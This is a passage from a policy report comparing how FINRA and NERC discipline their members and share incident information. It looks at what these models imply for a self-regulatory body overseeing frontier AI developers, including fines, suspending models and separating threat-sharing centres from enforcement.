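
1. Enforcement staff check that the evidence is sufficient and then tell the firm the proposed charges in a "Wells call", named after the lawyer whose committee recommended a similar practice at the SEC. The firm has 30 days to respond in writing.
2. The firm and FINRA may agree a settlement. If they do not, FINRA can file a formal complaint.
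3. A hearing panel decides a contested case. It usually consists of a professional hearing officer and two people with experience in the industry.
4. Either side can appeal to the National Adjudicatory Council, a FINRA committee with members from inside and outside the industry.
5. The firm can then appeal to the SEC, which may reduce or cancel the sanction but may not increase it, and finally to a federal court of appeals.

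Most cases end in settlement, usually without the firm admitting or denying the findings. SG Americas Securities, for example, accepted a censure and a $90,000 fine on those terms (FINRA, 2026). Every month FINRA publishes the names of the firms and individuals it has disciplined, and it keeps a searchable record of its formal actions.

The National Adjudicatory Council publishes guidelines on the usual range of fines for each kind of violation. According to Mondaq's *Report From FINRA Enforcement External Review*, hearing panels generally stay close to these ranges, but enforcement staff sometimes demand much more from larger firms in settlements and cite earlier settlements as justification. A law firm that advises companies in such cases wrote the report, so it reflects those companies' complaints.

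FINRA had hired two outside experts, a law professor and a former SEC commissioner, to examine these complaints. Their report, *Recommendations Based on Review of FINRA Enforcement Program* (Eckert and Paredes, 2026), made 24 recommendations. According to National Law Review's *FINRA Considers Substantial Changes to Enforcement Program*, these include requiring senior staff to approve demands for information and letting firms challenge excessive demands before a neutral decision-maker. The reviewers also proposed a five-year limit on how far back FINRA may look for some violations. FINRA has no formal limit now, and a lawyer quoted in The Daily Upside's *New FINRA Report Aims at Making Enforcement a Little Less Painful* said that it had sometimes looked back ten years. FINRA welcomed the report without promising to adopt all of it.

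Some of these changes would correct an imbalance, because a small firm has little defence against an investigator who can demand records without a court order or a time limit. But a right to challenge each demand would also help large firms with good lawyers delay investigations, and nearly every member of an AI self-regulatory organization would be such a firm.

### Fewer cases at FINRA

The table combines FINRA's *Key Statistics* for 2020 to 2024 with its annual report for 2025. The number of disciplinary actions in 2025 is an estimate based on Ascent's figure of a 14.4 percent fall.

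| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| New disciplinary actions | 808 | 782 | 743 | 610 | 730 | about 625 |
| Firms expelled | 2 | 1 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Firms suspended | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Individuals barred | 246 | 269 | 227 | 178 | 182 | 187 |
| Individuals suspended | 375 | 386 | 328 | 257 | 354 | 235 |
| Restitution ordered, $ million | 25.2 | 47.0 | 26.2 | 7.5 | 24.0 | 17.1 |

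FINRA imposed $74.2 million in fines in 2025, according to its *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies*. More than a third of that came from one case, a $26 million fine against two Robinhood companies for failures in supervision and anti-money-laundering controls. Without that fine, the total would have been 15 percent lower than in 2024, according to an analysis by the law firm Eversheds Sutherland, reported in Chief Investment Officer's *FINRA Enforcement Cases Fell in 2025, While Settlement Volume Rose*. FINRA and the law firm count cases differently, but both found a decline. The law firm's count fell from 552 to 431.

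These figures do not show whether brokers behaved better or FINRA became more lenient. A fall in formal cases could also reflect a change in FINRA's methods. FINRA points out that its count excludes the many investigations that end in informal action or none, and in 2025 it expanded a programme that lets firms fix some problems without a formal review.

The decline has also been uneven. InvestmentNews' *Small B-Ds still get plenty of FINRA's ire* (2026) reports that another law firm, CSG Law, found formal actions against small firms rose by 27 percent in 2025, to 103, while actions against large firms fell by more than 30 percent. CSG Law also claimed that actions against small firms had risen by more than 90 percent since 2020, but FINRA said the increase was far smaller. More than 2,900 of FINRA's members are small and about 150 are large, so the number of cases alone is weak evidence that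 FINRA singles out small firms. Some executives at small firms suspect that FINRA pursues them to keep its numbers up. FINRA says that it sets no target for fines and that its operating budget assumes it will collect none.

### What makes the threat credible

FINRA expels few firms, but its members know that expulsion would probably end their business. A barred individual cannot work for any other member firm. FINRA can still bring a case for two years after a resignation. In 2024 a federal appeals court restricted FINRA's power to expel a firm before the SEC has reviewed the decision.

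A utility cannot escape NERC's rules by resigning. But its customers need it to keep running, whatever it has done, so NERC has to rely on fines, orders to correct the problem and the prospect that FERC will step in. In cyber cases, secrecy removes most of the pressure that bad publicity could add.

The supervisor's own enforcement power matters most when the SRO does nothing, because a supervisor that could only review penalties could not act if the SRO protected a member by never opening a case. The SEC can bring its own case against a broker-dealer, revoke the firm's registration, and sanction FINRA itself for failing to enforce the rules. FERC can likewise penalise a utility that NERC has not acted against.

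The supervisor can use this power only if it knows about the violation. FERC requires NERC to report every violation, even minor ones. In 2025, FINRA referred 1,729 cases of possible fraud, insider trading or other misconduct to the SEC, other regulators or law enforcement. A second enforcer can still miss what the first missed, as the SEC did with Bernard Madoff's fraud.

### Sanctions for a frontier developer

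Thomas proposes that an SRO for AI should be able to fine a developer, suspend a model temporarily and, in extreme cases, bar the developer from operating. In his example, a model scores above a set threshold on a test of biological risk, so the developer must run further safety tests before release. If the developer releases the model without completing them, the SRO can suspend the model and fine the developer. If the SRO fails to act, the supervising agency can ask a court to suspend the model.

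Fines for AI developers would have to be much larger than those in the electricity industry. Thomas says that frontier models already cost billions of dollars in computing power, so a $10 million penalty would add less than 1 percent to a model's cost. A developer in a close race might gladly pay that to release its model a few weeks earlier.

Suspension would hurt far more than a fine, because it would stop the model's revenue and send its customers to competitors. It would also be difficult to use against a successful model, because switching the model off could harm the hospitals, banks and government agencies that might depend on it. NERC has much the same problem with utilities. The SRO would therefore need steps between a fine and a complete shutdown, such as blocking new customers or disabling one dangerous capability.

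A suspension would not stop people from using a model if the developer had already published its weights, the numerical parameters needed to run it, because they could keep using their copies. An order that covered only sales would let the developer keep using the model internally, so it would not protect against dangers from that use.

An equivalent of FINRA's Rule 8210 might be useful more often than suspension. After an incident, the SRO could demand test results, logs of what the model did and testimony from engineers. FINRA's rule does not reach outside suppliers, so the SRO would need to extend this power by law or contract to the cloud companies that run the models. Compulsory testimony could also make engineers more guarded in the reports they volunteer. NERC proposed a partial remedy in late 2024. During a grace period after some new standards take effect, companies could share their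 early experience without fear of penalties. AI rules would probably need a similar grace period, because their first versions are likely to contain mistakes.

NERC's 30-day wait is reasonable for a fine over a past violation but far too long for a model that is causing harm now. An AI body would need to suspend such a model at once and have the supervisor review the order within days. FINRA has an expedited procedure for temporary orders that stop certain violations while the full case continues. But its hearing panels can draw on people from thousands of firms. With only a dozen AI developers, almost any panel member from the industry would work for a competitor of the accused company and could benefit from the suspension, so panel members would have to come from outside.

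## How the E-ISAC handles incidents inside NERC

A utility that finds an intruder on its network may also discover that it has broken one of NERC's cybersecurity standards, perhaps by leaving a former contractor's account open. NERC forbids E-ISAC staff to tell enforcement staff what they learn about possible violations, so that fear of a fine does not keep utilities from reporting intruders.

### Origins and organization

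In May 1998 President Clinton signed Presidential Decision Directive 63, which encouraged the industries that run critical infrastructure to set up centres for sharing information about threats. The electricity industry set up its centre in 1999, according to NERC's *E-ISAC Celebrates 25 Years of Cyber and Physical Security Leadership and Collaboration* (2024). NERC's standards were still voluntary then, so it could not fine the utilities that sent it reports. After Congress gave NERC enforcement powers in 2005, NERC needed to separate the existing centre from its enforcement work.

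The E-ISAC has its own chief executive, Michael Ball, but it is not a separate company. The minutes in NERC's *Board of Trustees Mid-year Meeting* (2026) list him and two E-ISAC vice presidents among NERC's staff. One vice president runs security operations and intelligence, and the other deals with members and partners. A Member Executive Committee represents the utilities that use the centre, and its chairman was due to address NERC's trustees in June 2026.

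The E-ISAC depends on NERC for much of its funding. In their *Comments on 2027 Business Plan and Budget* (2026), the American Public Power Association and two allied groups asked NERC to check whether its growing work on threat intelligence and AI security duplicates what federal agencies already do.

The E-ISAC's watch team answers the phone at all hours. According to its *Information Sharing Guide* (2026), members can also report by email, through automated connections, or on a members' website where they can post anonymously. The guide's examples of what to report include phishing emails, malware, drones over a substation, gunfire, and strangers photographing a site. The E-ISAC asks for incomplete reports too, because an event that looks minor to one utility may be part of a pattern across several.

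### What utilities must report

Most of this sharing is voluntary, but a standard called CIP-008 requires utilities to report certain cyber incidents. For years it produced few reports, because a utility had to report an incident only if it had "compromised or disrupted one or more reliability tasks", such as balancing supply and demand. Utilities did not have to report an intruder who had broken in but had not yet interfered with any of those tasks. NERC recorded no reportable incidents in 2015 or 2016. In 2016, a federal team that helps industrial companies deal with cyberattacks responded to 59 incidents in the energy sector, which also includes oil and gas.

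FERC warned in *Cyber Security Incident Reporting Reliability Standards* (2018) that this threshold "may understate the true scope" of the threats to the grid. It ordered NERC to extend reporting to attempted intrusions, standardise what each report contains, and set deadlines. It also wanted a public summary every year, without company names.

The counts of zero incidents may partly reflect under-reporting by some utilities, but the old definition of a reportable incident was so narrow that a utility could comply fully and never report anything. FERC broadened the definition, which is easier to change than a company's willingness to report.

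FERC did not ask to receive the reports itself. As NERC's *Technical Rationale and Justification for Reliability Standard CIP-008-6* (2018) explains, they continued to go to the E-ISAC, with a copy to the Department of Homeland Security. That department's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) now receives the copies. This keeps the reports away from FERC, which supervises penalties, but the E-ISAC could hardly conceal a serious incident to protect a member, because a federal agency outside NERC also has the report.

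FERC approved the new version, CIP-008-6, in 2019, and it took effect in January 2021. The deadlines below come from a summary in *Incident Response and Incident Management* (2020) by ReliabilityFirst, one of the Regional Entities.

| What the utility has found | Deadline for telling the E-ISAC and CISA |
|---|---|
| A reportable incident, in which someone has compromised or disrupted a protected system | One hour |
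| An attempt to compromise a protected system | End of the next calendar day |
| New information about an incident already reported | Seven calendar days |

These deadlines follow FERC's view, which Power Magazine reported in 2018, that the time allowed should depend on the risk. FERC thought malware inside a utility's protected network might justify a one-hour deadline, while a failed attempt to get in could be reported later.

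Each reporting period starts when the utility determines what has happened. An intruder may have been inside its systems for months by then, and a utility that investigates slowly reports late without breaking the rule. Utilities also write their own criteria for what counts as an attempt. They need some discretion because automated programs scan internet-connected systems all day, and reporting every scan would overwhelm the E-ISAC. But two utilities can see the same activity and disagree about whether they must report it.

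The protected systems include the control systems, the electronic perimeter around them, and the equipment that controls or monitors access through that perimeter. CIP-008 covers only systems whose failure would have a high or medium impact on the grid. Low-impact systems fall under CIP-003, a standard with lighter duties. The 11 revised cybersecurity standards that FERC approved in March 2026 take effect only in 2028, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026), so they have not yet changed any deadline.

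The Energy Department has its own mandatory form, OE-417, for reporting cyber incidents, physical attacks and major outages. Reports of the most urgent events are due within an hour. To reduce paperwork, a utility can use the same form to notify the E-ISAC and CISA, as Texas RE's *Cyber Security Incidents* explains.

### One intrusion, hour by hour

Suppose an engineer at a large transmission utility notices hundreds of failed logins on a server that remote staff use to reach the control centre. The utility does not yet know whether this is an attack or a broken program, so no reporting deadline applies yet. It can still call the E-ISAC's watch team and share the internet addresses the logins came from.

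Suppose a utility concludes at 4 p.m. on a Tuesday that someone is trying to break into a server that controls access to its protected network. It has until the end of Wednesday to report the attempt. At 6 p.m. it finds that one login succeeded. Because of what the server controls, this is a reportable incident even though the intruder has not touched the control systems, and the utility must notify the E-ISAC and CISA by 7 p.m. Under the rule in force before 2021, it might not have had to report anything.

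The first report will probably contain little detail. CIP-008 requires the utility to report what it knows about the effect on its operations, the method of attack and how far the intruder got. On Friday, investigators trace the login to a password stolen from a software supplier. The utility has seven days to add that information, but other customers of the same supplier would benefit from hearing it at once.

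E-ISAC analysts compare the report with what other members have sent and look for the attacker's addresses elsewhere. They can then post a bulletin that leaves out the utility's name. An automated service called ESSIX sends technical details, such as those addresses, to members' security software, so a utility can search its own network without waiting for someone to read the bulletin. The affected utility and any specialists it hires are still responsible for removing the intruder.

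The investigation may also show that the utility ignored a rule on remote access. E-ISAC staff are not allowed to report this to NERC's enforcement staff. The utility can report the violation itself to its Regional Entity and hope for a smaller penalty, or wait and see whether an auditor finds it.

In March 2019, an attacker exploited a known flaw in the firewalls of a company that ran wind and solar plants in the western United States. The firewalls kept restarting for about ten hours, and each restart cut communication between the control centre and some of its sites for less than five minutes. The company lost no generation. The Energy Department's public list of incidents recorded the event without naming the company, which journalists later identified as sPower through a Freedom of Information Act request. In September 2019, NERC published advice to other utilities based on the case,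 including the need to keep such equipment updated. This is a good example of learning from an incident, but six months is a long time to leave a known flaw unexplained to the wider industry. The E-ISAC may have warned its members privately much sooner.

### Voluntary reports, sensors and exercises

Mandatory reporting gets information from companies that would rather say nothing. It also gives the federal government a copy of each report, and the reports are easier to compare because they have the same basic contents. But a utility reports under CIP-008 only after deciding that the rule applies. Because it faces a one-hour deadline and a possible penalty, it has little reason to volunteer more than the required facts.

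Voluntary reports can come earlier than the mandatory ones under CIP-008 and cover far more. Attackers often enter through ordinary business computers, which CIP-008 mostly leaves out, and a physical attack may begin with someone watching a substation. An engineer can also call the watch team to say that something looks odd without committing the company to a formal finding. But nobody knows what goes unreported. Utilities with large security teams probably notice and report the most, so a region with few reports may be safe or may have poor detection.

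The E-ISAC has several ways to gather information without waiting for a utility to recognize an incident. The most ambitious is the Cybersecurity Risk Information Sharing Program (CRISP), which it runs with the Energy Department. Participating companies pay a fee and install devices that collect data on traffic in their business networks. Analysts search the data for signs of known attackers and for activity that appears at several companies at once. The Energy Department receives information from the program and contributes its own. CRISP is also open to oil and gas companies.

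The Energy Department estimated several years ago that the utilities in CRISP served more than 75 percent of electricity customers in the continental United States. A relatively small number of large utilities can account for that share, and small rural utilities are less likely to pay for the service. The devices monitor business networks, so they can miss an attacker who reaches the control systems by another route.

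A simpler programme, VISOR, uses public search tools to find members' equipment that is visible from the internet and may have outdated software or unsafe settings. E-ISAC analysts check the findings before warning the member. In another, utilities send spreadsheets of physical security incidents every week or month, and the E-ISAC shows each one how its record compares with others'. This gives utilities something in return for their data, which may encourage reporting more than appeals to the common good would.

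Every two years NERC also runs GridEx, an exercise in which utilities and government agencies respond to a simulated combination of cyber and physical attacks. More than 15,000 people from about 250 organizations took part in 2023, by NERC's count. According to HSToday, NERC uses participants' observations to recommend improvements to the industry. The exercise tests coordination that a utility cannot practise alone, such as deciding with its neighbours and federal officials whose instructions to follow. It also lets people report mistakes that have harmed nobody. Participation is voluntary, so the utilities least prepared for an attack may also be the least likely to take part.

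### Alerts that require an answer

NERC can issue a formal alert, at one of three levels, when a problem affects much of the industry. Some alerts concern attackers, and others concern engineering problems outside the E-ISAC's main work.

| Level | Content | Must recipients respond? | Must they take the actions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Advisory | Information | No | No |
| 2, Recommendation | Specific recommended actions | Yes | No |
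| 3, Essential Action | Actions NERC considers essential, approved by its trustees | Yes | No |

NERC's data-centre alert of May 2026 was only its third Level 3 alert, according to an energy analyst quoted in *AI boom sparks rare warning of 'significant risks' to grid* (Marshall, 2026). The first, in 2023, concerned winter preparation, and the second, in 2025, concerned solar, wind and battery equipment.

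The Virginia disturbance of July 2024 began when a lightning arrester, a fairly ordinary protective device, failed. The data centres switched to backup power to protect their computers and cooling, and no blackout followed. NERC sent a Level 2 alert on such loads in September 2025. Companies' answers to the alert showed that many had no procedures for dealing with these loads, and NERC's trustees cited those answers when they approved the Level 3 alert on April 16.

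The alert, NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), went out on May 4. It set out seven actions for the companies that plan and run the transmission system:

1. Collect detailed data on each site, including how fast its demand can change, when its protective equipment will disconnect it, and whether it trains AI models, mines cryptocurrency or does other computing.
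2. Study where the sudden loss of these loads could make the grid unstable.
3. Reassess a site when it grows, changes its electrical settings or switches to a very different use.
4. Test new sites as they enter service, where possible by raising and lowering the voltage by 10 percent.
5. Correct problems on the transmission side so that routine faults do not cut sites off, and help customers make their own equipment more tolerant of disturbances.
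6. Install devices that record how a site behaves during a disturbance.
7. Set up direct communication between grid control rooms and the sites.

The data centres were not among the initial recipients because NERC had not yet registered them. Utilities had to get much of the data from their customers, for example by requiring it as a condition of connection.

Morgan Lewis' *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers from Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026) explains that recipients had a week to acknowledge the alert and until August 3 to answer 33 questions. NERC promised in the alert not to penalise companies for not taking the actions, although not taking them could still violate an existing standard that required the same thing. Two months later, NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) said companies "must implement" the actions, but the alert is the better guide to the legal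 position and makes clear that they are not binding.

A company could therefore satisfy the alert by admitting that it had done nothing. But the compulsory answers to the Level 2 alert still gave NERC evidence of an industry-wide gap, and it could use that evidence to justify stronger measures. Answers to the Level 3 alert could likewise inform later standards. Utilities also had a reason to act early, because the analyst quoted by Marshall expected the binding standards to resemble the alert.

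NERC must combine the American companies' answers into an anonymized report for FERC. This protects details that could help an attacker, but FERC learns how common a weakness is without learning which utilities have it. FERC would have to ask NERC or the utilities for more information.

The draft that Marshall saw called for planners to study the grid's margin of stability at least once a year in areas with large AI facilities, but the seven actions NERC issued set no such interval. The trustees had allowed NERC's chief executive to make changes in response to comments from the industry and others, so the omission may reflect pressure from utilities or good technical reasons for a flexible schedule.

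The Data Center Coalition, which represents the companies that own these sites, asked that any new standards not single out one industry. It said that better communication between NERC, utilities and data centres in Virginia had already greatly reduced such sudden switches to backup power. The coalition has an interest in making that claim, but if the claim is true, the seventh action may be among the cheapest and most useful on the list.

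NERC took about 14 months after the Virginia disturbance to issue the Level 2 alert and nearly 22 months to issue the Level 3 alert. Those delays may be tolerable for a growing engineering problem that needs study. During a cyberattack, utilities depend on the E-ISAC's calls, bulletins and automated warnings, which do not require a vote by the trustees.

### The firewall and its exceptions

Under NERC's code of conduct, E-ISAC staff may not share information about possible violations, and compliance staff may not seek it from them. NERC told Utility Dive that it also separates the two groups of staff and their computer networks. The E-ISAC promises to remove details that identify a member before it distributes information more widely, unless the member agrees to their release.

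As an exception, the E-ISAC can share information with NERC and the Regional Entities for writing standards, and NERC has had to reassure FERC that this does not breach companies' confidentiality, according to RTO Insider's *NERC Clarifies Information Sharing, APBs in Compliance Filing*. Without an exception like this, NERC would have to write cyber standards without its best evidence about attacks. But people who know the industry well may recognise a utility from an unusual incident.

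The firewall also covers only information that passes through the E-ISAC. Auditors checking compliance with CIP-008 can ask a utility directly for its incident records. CISA and the Energy Department hold their own copies of mandatory reports, and NERC's code of conduct does not bind them. A utility that calls the E-ISAC can be fairly sure that the call itself will not start an investigation, but it has no immunity for any violation that let the attacker in.

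Federal law gives utilities some further protection when they share cyber information with the government. While Congress was considering whether to renew that law, NERC said in its *Statement on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* that the E-ISAC's own work would continue as usual even if the law lapsed, because the E-ISAC is a private body. This is a modest advantage of placing an incident centre outside government, though it would help less with CRISP, which relies on exchanging data with the Energy Department.

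NERC itself has to enforce most of the firewall between the E-ISAC and its regulatory oversight staff. The E-ISAC's chief executive and NERC's senior vice president for regulatory oversight work under the same board, and both attended the trustees' open meetings in February and April 2026. Neither fact suggests that anyone has leaked a report. But a utility deciding whether to call the E-ISAC has to trust the people on both sides of the firewall, because it would struggle to prove that a later audit began with something it said on the call.

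### Whether utilities trust it

The industry has long had doubts. In 2015 the Electricity Subsector Coordinating Council, through which utility chief executives work with federal officials, reviewed the centre. NERC gave the centre its present name that year, and the Member Executive Committee was formed around the same time. This committee of users can tell NERC when members are reluctant to report, but it also gives the utilities more influence over the centre that warns about them.

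The most direct outside criticism came in 2023 from CSC 2.0, which continues the work of the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, a body Congress set up to study national cyber policy. CSC 2.0 found the E-ISAC well resourced but concluded that its place within NERC may discourage utilities from sharing information. According to Utility Dive, the group called this "an obstacle without an obvious solution" because the E-ISAC would probably lose key funding and relationships if it were moved out of NERC. NERC replied by pointing to the code of conduct and the firewall.

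NERC's reply shows that the rules exist, which CSC 2.0 had not denied. Even if no E-ISAC employee has ever broken the code, a utility's lawyers may advise it not to report incidents, because one leak could do it serious harm and reports mostly benefit other companies. Reports would still mostly benefit other companies if the E-ISAC were independent.

The evidence on the other side is mostly praise from users. The E-ISAC's guide quotes members who answered a 2023 survey by J.D. Power, a market research company, and one who called the centre "the gold standard" for sharing information in the industry. A security specialist at another member credits the E-ISAC's analysis with a significant fall in incidents at several important sites. The E-ISAC chose these quotations for a document meant to encourage sharing, and praise from satisfied users is poor evidence about companies that don't share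 information.

Counts would be more useful. Without naming anyone, NERC could publish how many utilities sent at least one voluntary report each year, how often those reports came before a compulsory one, and whether a utility shared less after a large penalty. A drop in voluntary reports after a fine would suggest that utilities doubt the firewall, although a fined company might also have improved its security and had less to report. Comparing CRISP's findings with what participants reported themselves would be a stronger test, because the sensors record suspicious traffic whether or not a company reports it.

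## How finance separates surveillance from threat sharing

Broker-dealers can warn one another about a cyberattack without going through FINRA. The finance industry's incident centre, the Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center (FS-ISAC), dates from 1999 and circulates information about cyber threats. It is funded by its members, is not part of FINRA, and cannot punish anyone. FINRA looks for misconduct, and the SEC receives reports when the market's central computer systems fail. This division became less clear in March 2026, when FINRA opened its own threat-sharing centre.

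### How FINRA finds misconduct

FINRA can look for misconduct itself rather than wait for firms to admit it. Its market oversight staff monitor trading in listed and unlisted securities and in bonds, according to *Greg Ruppert*, a profile of the executive in charge published by the Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association (SIFMA), a trade group. Some of this surveillance covers several markets at once, which can reveal schemes that no single exchange would see in full. For example, a trader might place large orders on one exchange to push up a share's price, sell the same share on another exchange, and then cancel the orders.

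A suspicious pattern may have an innocent explanation. When FINRA refers a case to its enforcement department, Eckert and Paredes recommend telling the firm which assumptions and calculations made the trades look improper, unless the firm might misuse that knowledge.

FINRA also relies on firms to report on themselves. The main requirements and deadlines are in FINRA's *4530. Reporting Requirements*.

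| What the firm must report | Latest date |
|---|---|
| Specified events, such as an indictment, another regulator's finding, a customer's written allegation of theft, or a customer settlement above $25,000 | 30 calendar days after the firm knew or should have known |
| Its own conclusion that it or one of its people broke a financial law or rule | 30 calendar days after it reached that conclusion or reasonably should have |
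| Statistics on written customer complaints | The 15th of the month after the quarter ends |

A firm must report a violation it finds in its own conduct only if the violation could have a widespread impact, or if it comes from a serious failure of the firm's systems or practices that involves many customers, repeated errors or large sums.

FINRA starts the 30 days when a firm concludes that a violation occurred, or when a reasonable person with the same facts would have concluded so. FINRA's *Rule 4530 Frequently Asked Questions* explains that a firm still gathering facts has nothing to report yet, provided it does not delay the investigation deliberately or through negligence. Utilities have similar discretion over when their deadline for reporting a cyber incident begins, but they must then report within an hour.

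Rule 4530 is a poor source of warnings because it concerns misconduct by firms and their employees, not attacks on them. In one of FINRA's examples, a customer complains in writing about an unauthorized charge on a debit card linked to a brokerage account. The firm doesn't have to report this as an allegation of theft, because the customer has not accused the firm or its staff, but it must include the complaint in its quarterly statistics. If the complaint arrives on January 2, FINRA may not receive those statistics until April 15.

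### From a report to a disciplinary case

Most FINRA enforcement cases come from the risk, examination, surveillance, investigation and intelligence teams rather than from the enforcement department itself, FINRA's chief executive, Robert Cook, wrote in a message published with Eckert and Paredes' review. Staff in several departments may already have discussed possible charges before the referral. Enforcement now offers the firm an introductory meeting and an update at least every 90 days. The case may end in an informal cautionary letter or go through the disciplinary procedure.

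Before the rule took effect, firms worried that reporting their internal conclusions would expose them to enforcement actions. InvestmentNews' *New Finra reporting rule alarms B-Ds* (2011) described these worries, but it does not show what later happened to firms that reported.

To earn credit from FINRA for self-reporting, a firm must go well beyond what Rule 4530 requires. At a minimum, it must describe the conduct in detail and offer documents and witnesses. FINRA has since started a pilot programme to encourage self-reporting, which suggests that it wants more than the compulsory reports provide.

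Eckert and Paredes also think the presence of enforcement staff changes how firms behave. When such staff take an active part in a routine examination, they say, a firm may hire outside lawyers and treat the examination as a dispute. They base this on dozens of meetings and their own experience, and say they did no data analysis. They recommend keeping enforcement staff out of examinations except in urgent cases. Their recommendation doesn't cover cyberattack reports, but a firm deciding whether to report an attack would probably be cautious for the same reason.

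### When the regulator's own systems fail

An SRO can also be the victim or the cause of an incident. Under Regulation SCI, which the SEC adopted in 2014, FINRA and the stock exchanges must tell the SEC about outages and intrusions in their own important systems. According to Atwood (2023), the rule also covers options exchanges, registered clearing agencies (which settle trades between buyers and sellers), the body that writes rules for municipal bonds, and private trading venues that exceed certain trading volumes.

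The SEC therefore does not depend on FINRA's surveillance to learn of a failure at FINRA. This independence matters more as FINRA collects more information about its members' weaknesses. A list of which firms depend on which software suppliers would help FINRA during an attack, but it would also help the attacker.

When the SEC proposed extending Regulation SCI to some broker-dealers, SIFMA (2023) objected. It supported the rule for exchanges, clearing agencies and FINRA because firms have to rely on those bodies, but argued that broker-dealers have a different role and that regulators do not expect the same constant availability from them. Even though an industry group can be expected to oppose new duties for its members, the distinction is reasonable because customers may be able to use another broker during an outage, whereas brokers have no alternative to FINRA.

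### FINRA begins to share threat information

FINRA's first large effort to warn firms about outside threats used information it had gathered as a supervisor. In November 2023 it sent firms a questionnaire about their outside suppliers, especially those behind systems they could not operate without. Ruppert, in *Vendors, Intelligence Sharing and FINRA’s Mission*, describes how staff used the answers when something went wrong at a supplier:

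- In June 2024 they told firms that might be affected about a flaw in MOVEit, a file-transfer product, and how to reduce the risk.
- In July 2024 they kept firms informed about the CrowdStrike outage and warned that criminals were using it as a pretext for phishing.
- In March 2025 they contacted firms about an alleged breach at Oracle, including firms whose data the attacker claimed to have.

Ruppert writes that in several cases FINRA reached firms before they had heard of the problem elsewhere. This is an advantage of a regulator that knows its members' suppliers. But Bryan Smith, who runs FINRA's complex investigations and intelligence group, said in a podcast by FINRA (2025) that some firms had pushed back and asked what FINRA would do with so much information.

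FINRA launched its Financial Intelligence Fusion Center at the end of March 2026, after a pilot with a group of firms. Firms submit signs of an attack or fraud through a secure website. Analysts look for connections, remove details that identify the submitting firm, and publish alerts to the firms that have joined. Using the centre is free and voluntary. In the pilot, firms complained that tips to regulators and agencies often disappeared into a "black hole", so an analyst now answers every submission personally.

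FINRA (2026) reports that on the first day, three firms submitted what looked like the same phishing email. Analysts compared it with earlier scams and sent an alert within two hours, with details firms could use to block the messages. In another case, the centre noticed someone apparently scanning a small firm's public systems for weaknesses and warned the firm, which blocked the activity and found no intrusion. FINRA chose both stories to promote the centre, and neither involved a difficult attack. Still, they show that an SRO can send a useful warning within hours when no board or supervisor has to approve it.

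By August 12, more than 1,000 firms, nearly a third of FINRA's membership, had enrolled, according to FINRA's *FIFC Reaches 1,000 Users* (2026). But a firm can enrol just to read the alerts, so this figure is weak evidence of how willing firms are to report.

### How separate the fusion centre is

David Ring, a senior director in FINRA's threat intelligence team, promised on the 2026 podcast that FINRA does not ask for this information in order to start examinations or other regulatory action. He said there had been "zero examples" of FINRA using a submission against the firm that sent it. The centre was about four months old at the time, so there had been little time for such a case to appear.

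FINRA's promise is less formal than the E-ISAC's firewall, which is part of NERC's code of conduct. In *Financial Intelligence Fusion Center (FIFC)*, a public page of questions and answers, FINRA promises that submissions will not become public and that alerts will not identify firms. The page contains no ban on passing submissions to examiners or enforcement staff. FINRA was still considering whether to allow anonymous submissions, which the E-ISAC already accepts on its members' website.

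FINRA's structure is another reason for firms to be cautious. Its new Regulatory Operations department, run by Ruppert, combines the intelligence teams with examinations, surveillance, investigations and enforcement. The head of threat intelligence in 2025, Brita Bayatmakou, had previously built and led the unit that investigates cyber cases. Such experience improves warnings, but it also means the people who receive reports work closely with people who build cases. Cook's list of teams that refer cases to enforcement includes intelligence. These teams have many sources, so his statement does not contradict Ring's promise, but a cautious lawyer would want a written rule that reconciles the two.

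Suppose a criminal uses stolen passwords to enter 60 customer accounts at a broker-dealer. The firm blocks the criminal and sends the internet addresses used in the attack to the FS-ISAC and the fusion centre that day. Rule 4530 does not require the firm to report the break-in itself. Three weeks later, the firm discovers that it had switched off a login check in breach of FINRA's rules. Because many customers were affected, it now has 30 days to report its own violation, even though it already sent information about the attack to the fusion centre. FINRA's examiners can then refer the case to enforcement staff, who can demand the firm's records even if the fusion centre's analysts tell them nothing.

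A promise of separation therefore gives this firm little protection. It would matter more to a firm that did not yet know whether it was at fault, or whose violation was too small to report. Such firms are also the most likely to stay silent if they distrust the promise.

### Joined and separate centres compared

| | E-ISAC, inside NERC | FS-ISAC, outside FINRA | Fusion centre, inside FINRA |
|---|---|---|---|
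| Protection from enforcement | A code of conduct | The centre has no enforcement power | A public promise by staff |
| Compulsory reports to the centre | Yes, for certain cyber incidents | No | No |
| Time allowed for a first report | One hour for the most serious incidents | No legal deadline | No legal deadline |
| What the supervisor learns | FERC gets summaries without company names | The SEC has no claim to reports through its supervision of FINRA | The SEC can question FINRA about the centre |

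The case for a separate centre is strongest on candour. A firm that reports to the FS-ISAC does not have to trust a firewall, because the FS-ISAC has no enforcement staff. CSC 2.0 made much the same argument about electricity, and the worries of 2011 and the views of Eckert and Paredes also support it. But this evidence concerns what companies fear or what experienced people believe, and none of it measures whether companies report more to a separate centre. The fusion centre offers a chance to find out, since many firms could report the same attack to both FINRA and the FS-ISAC. If firms regularly told the FS-ISAC about attacks that they kept from FINRA, the case for separation would be much stronger.

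A threat-sharing centre that is separate from the regulator lacks the power to demand facts. The FS-ISAC cannot compel a firm to answer, while FINRA can demand records from any member. A centre joined to the regulator can also receive compulsory reports directly, as the E-ISAC does. In finance, the compulsory reports under Rule 4530 go to FINRA and arrive too late to help with a response. The supplier questionnaire was more useful because FINRA collected the answers before anything went wrong. A separate centre could ask the same questions, but the firms with the most to hide could ignore them.

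A threat-sharing centre can be joined to a regulator and still send warnings quickly. The fusion centre's first alert took two hours, and the E-ISAC sends some warnings automatically. But these examples do not show that a joined centre is faster than a separate one, and a phishing email is much easier to analyse than an intrusion through an unknown flaw. Speed probably depends more on whether analysts can publish without asking permission and on how early firms call them.

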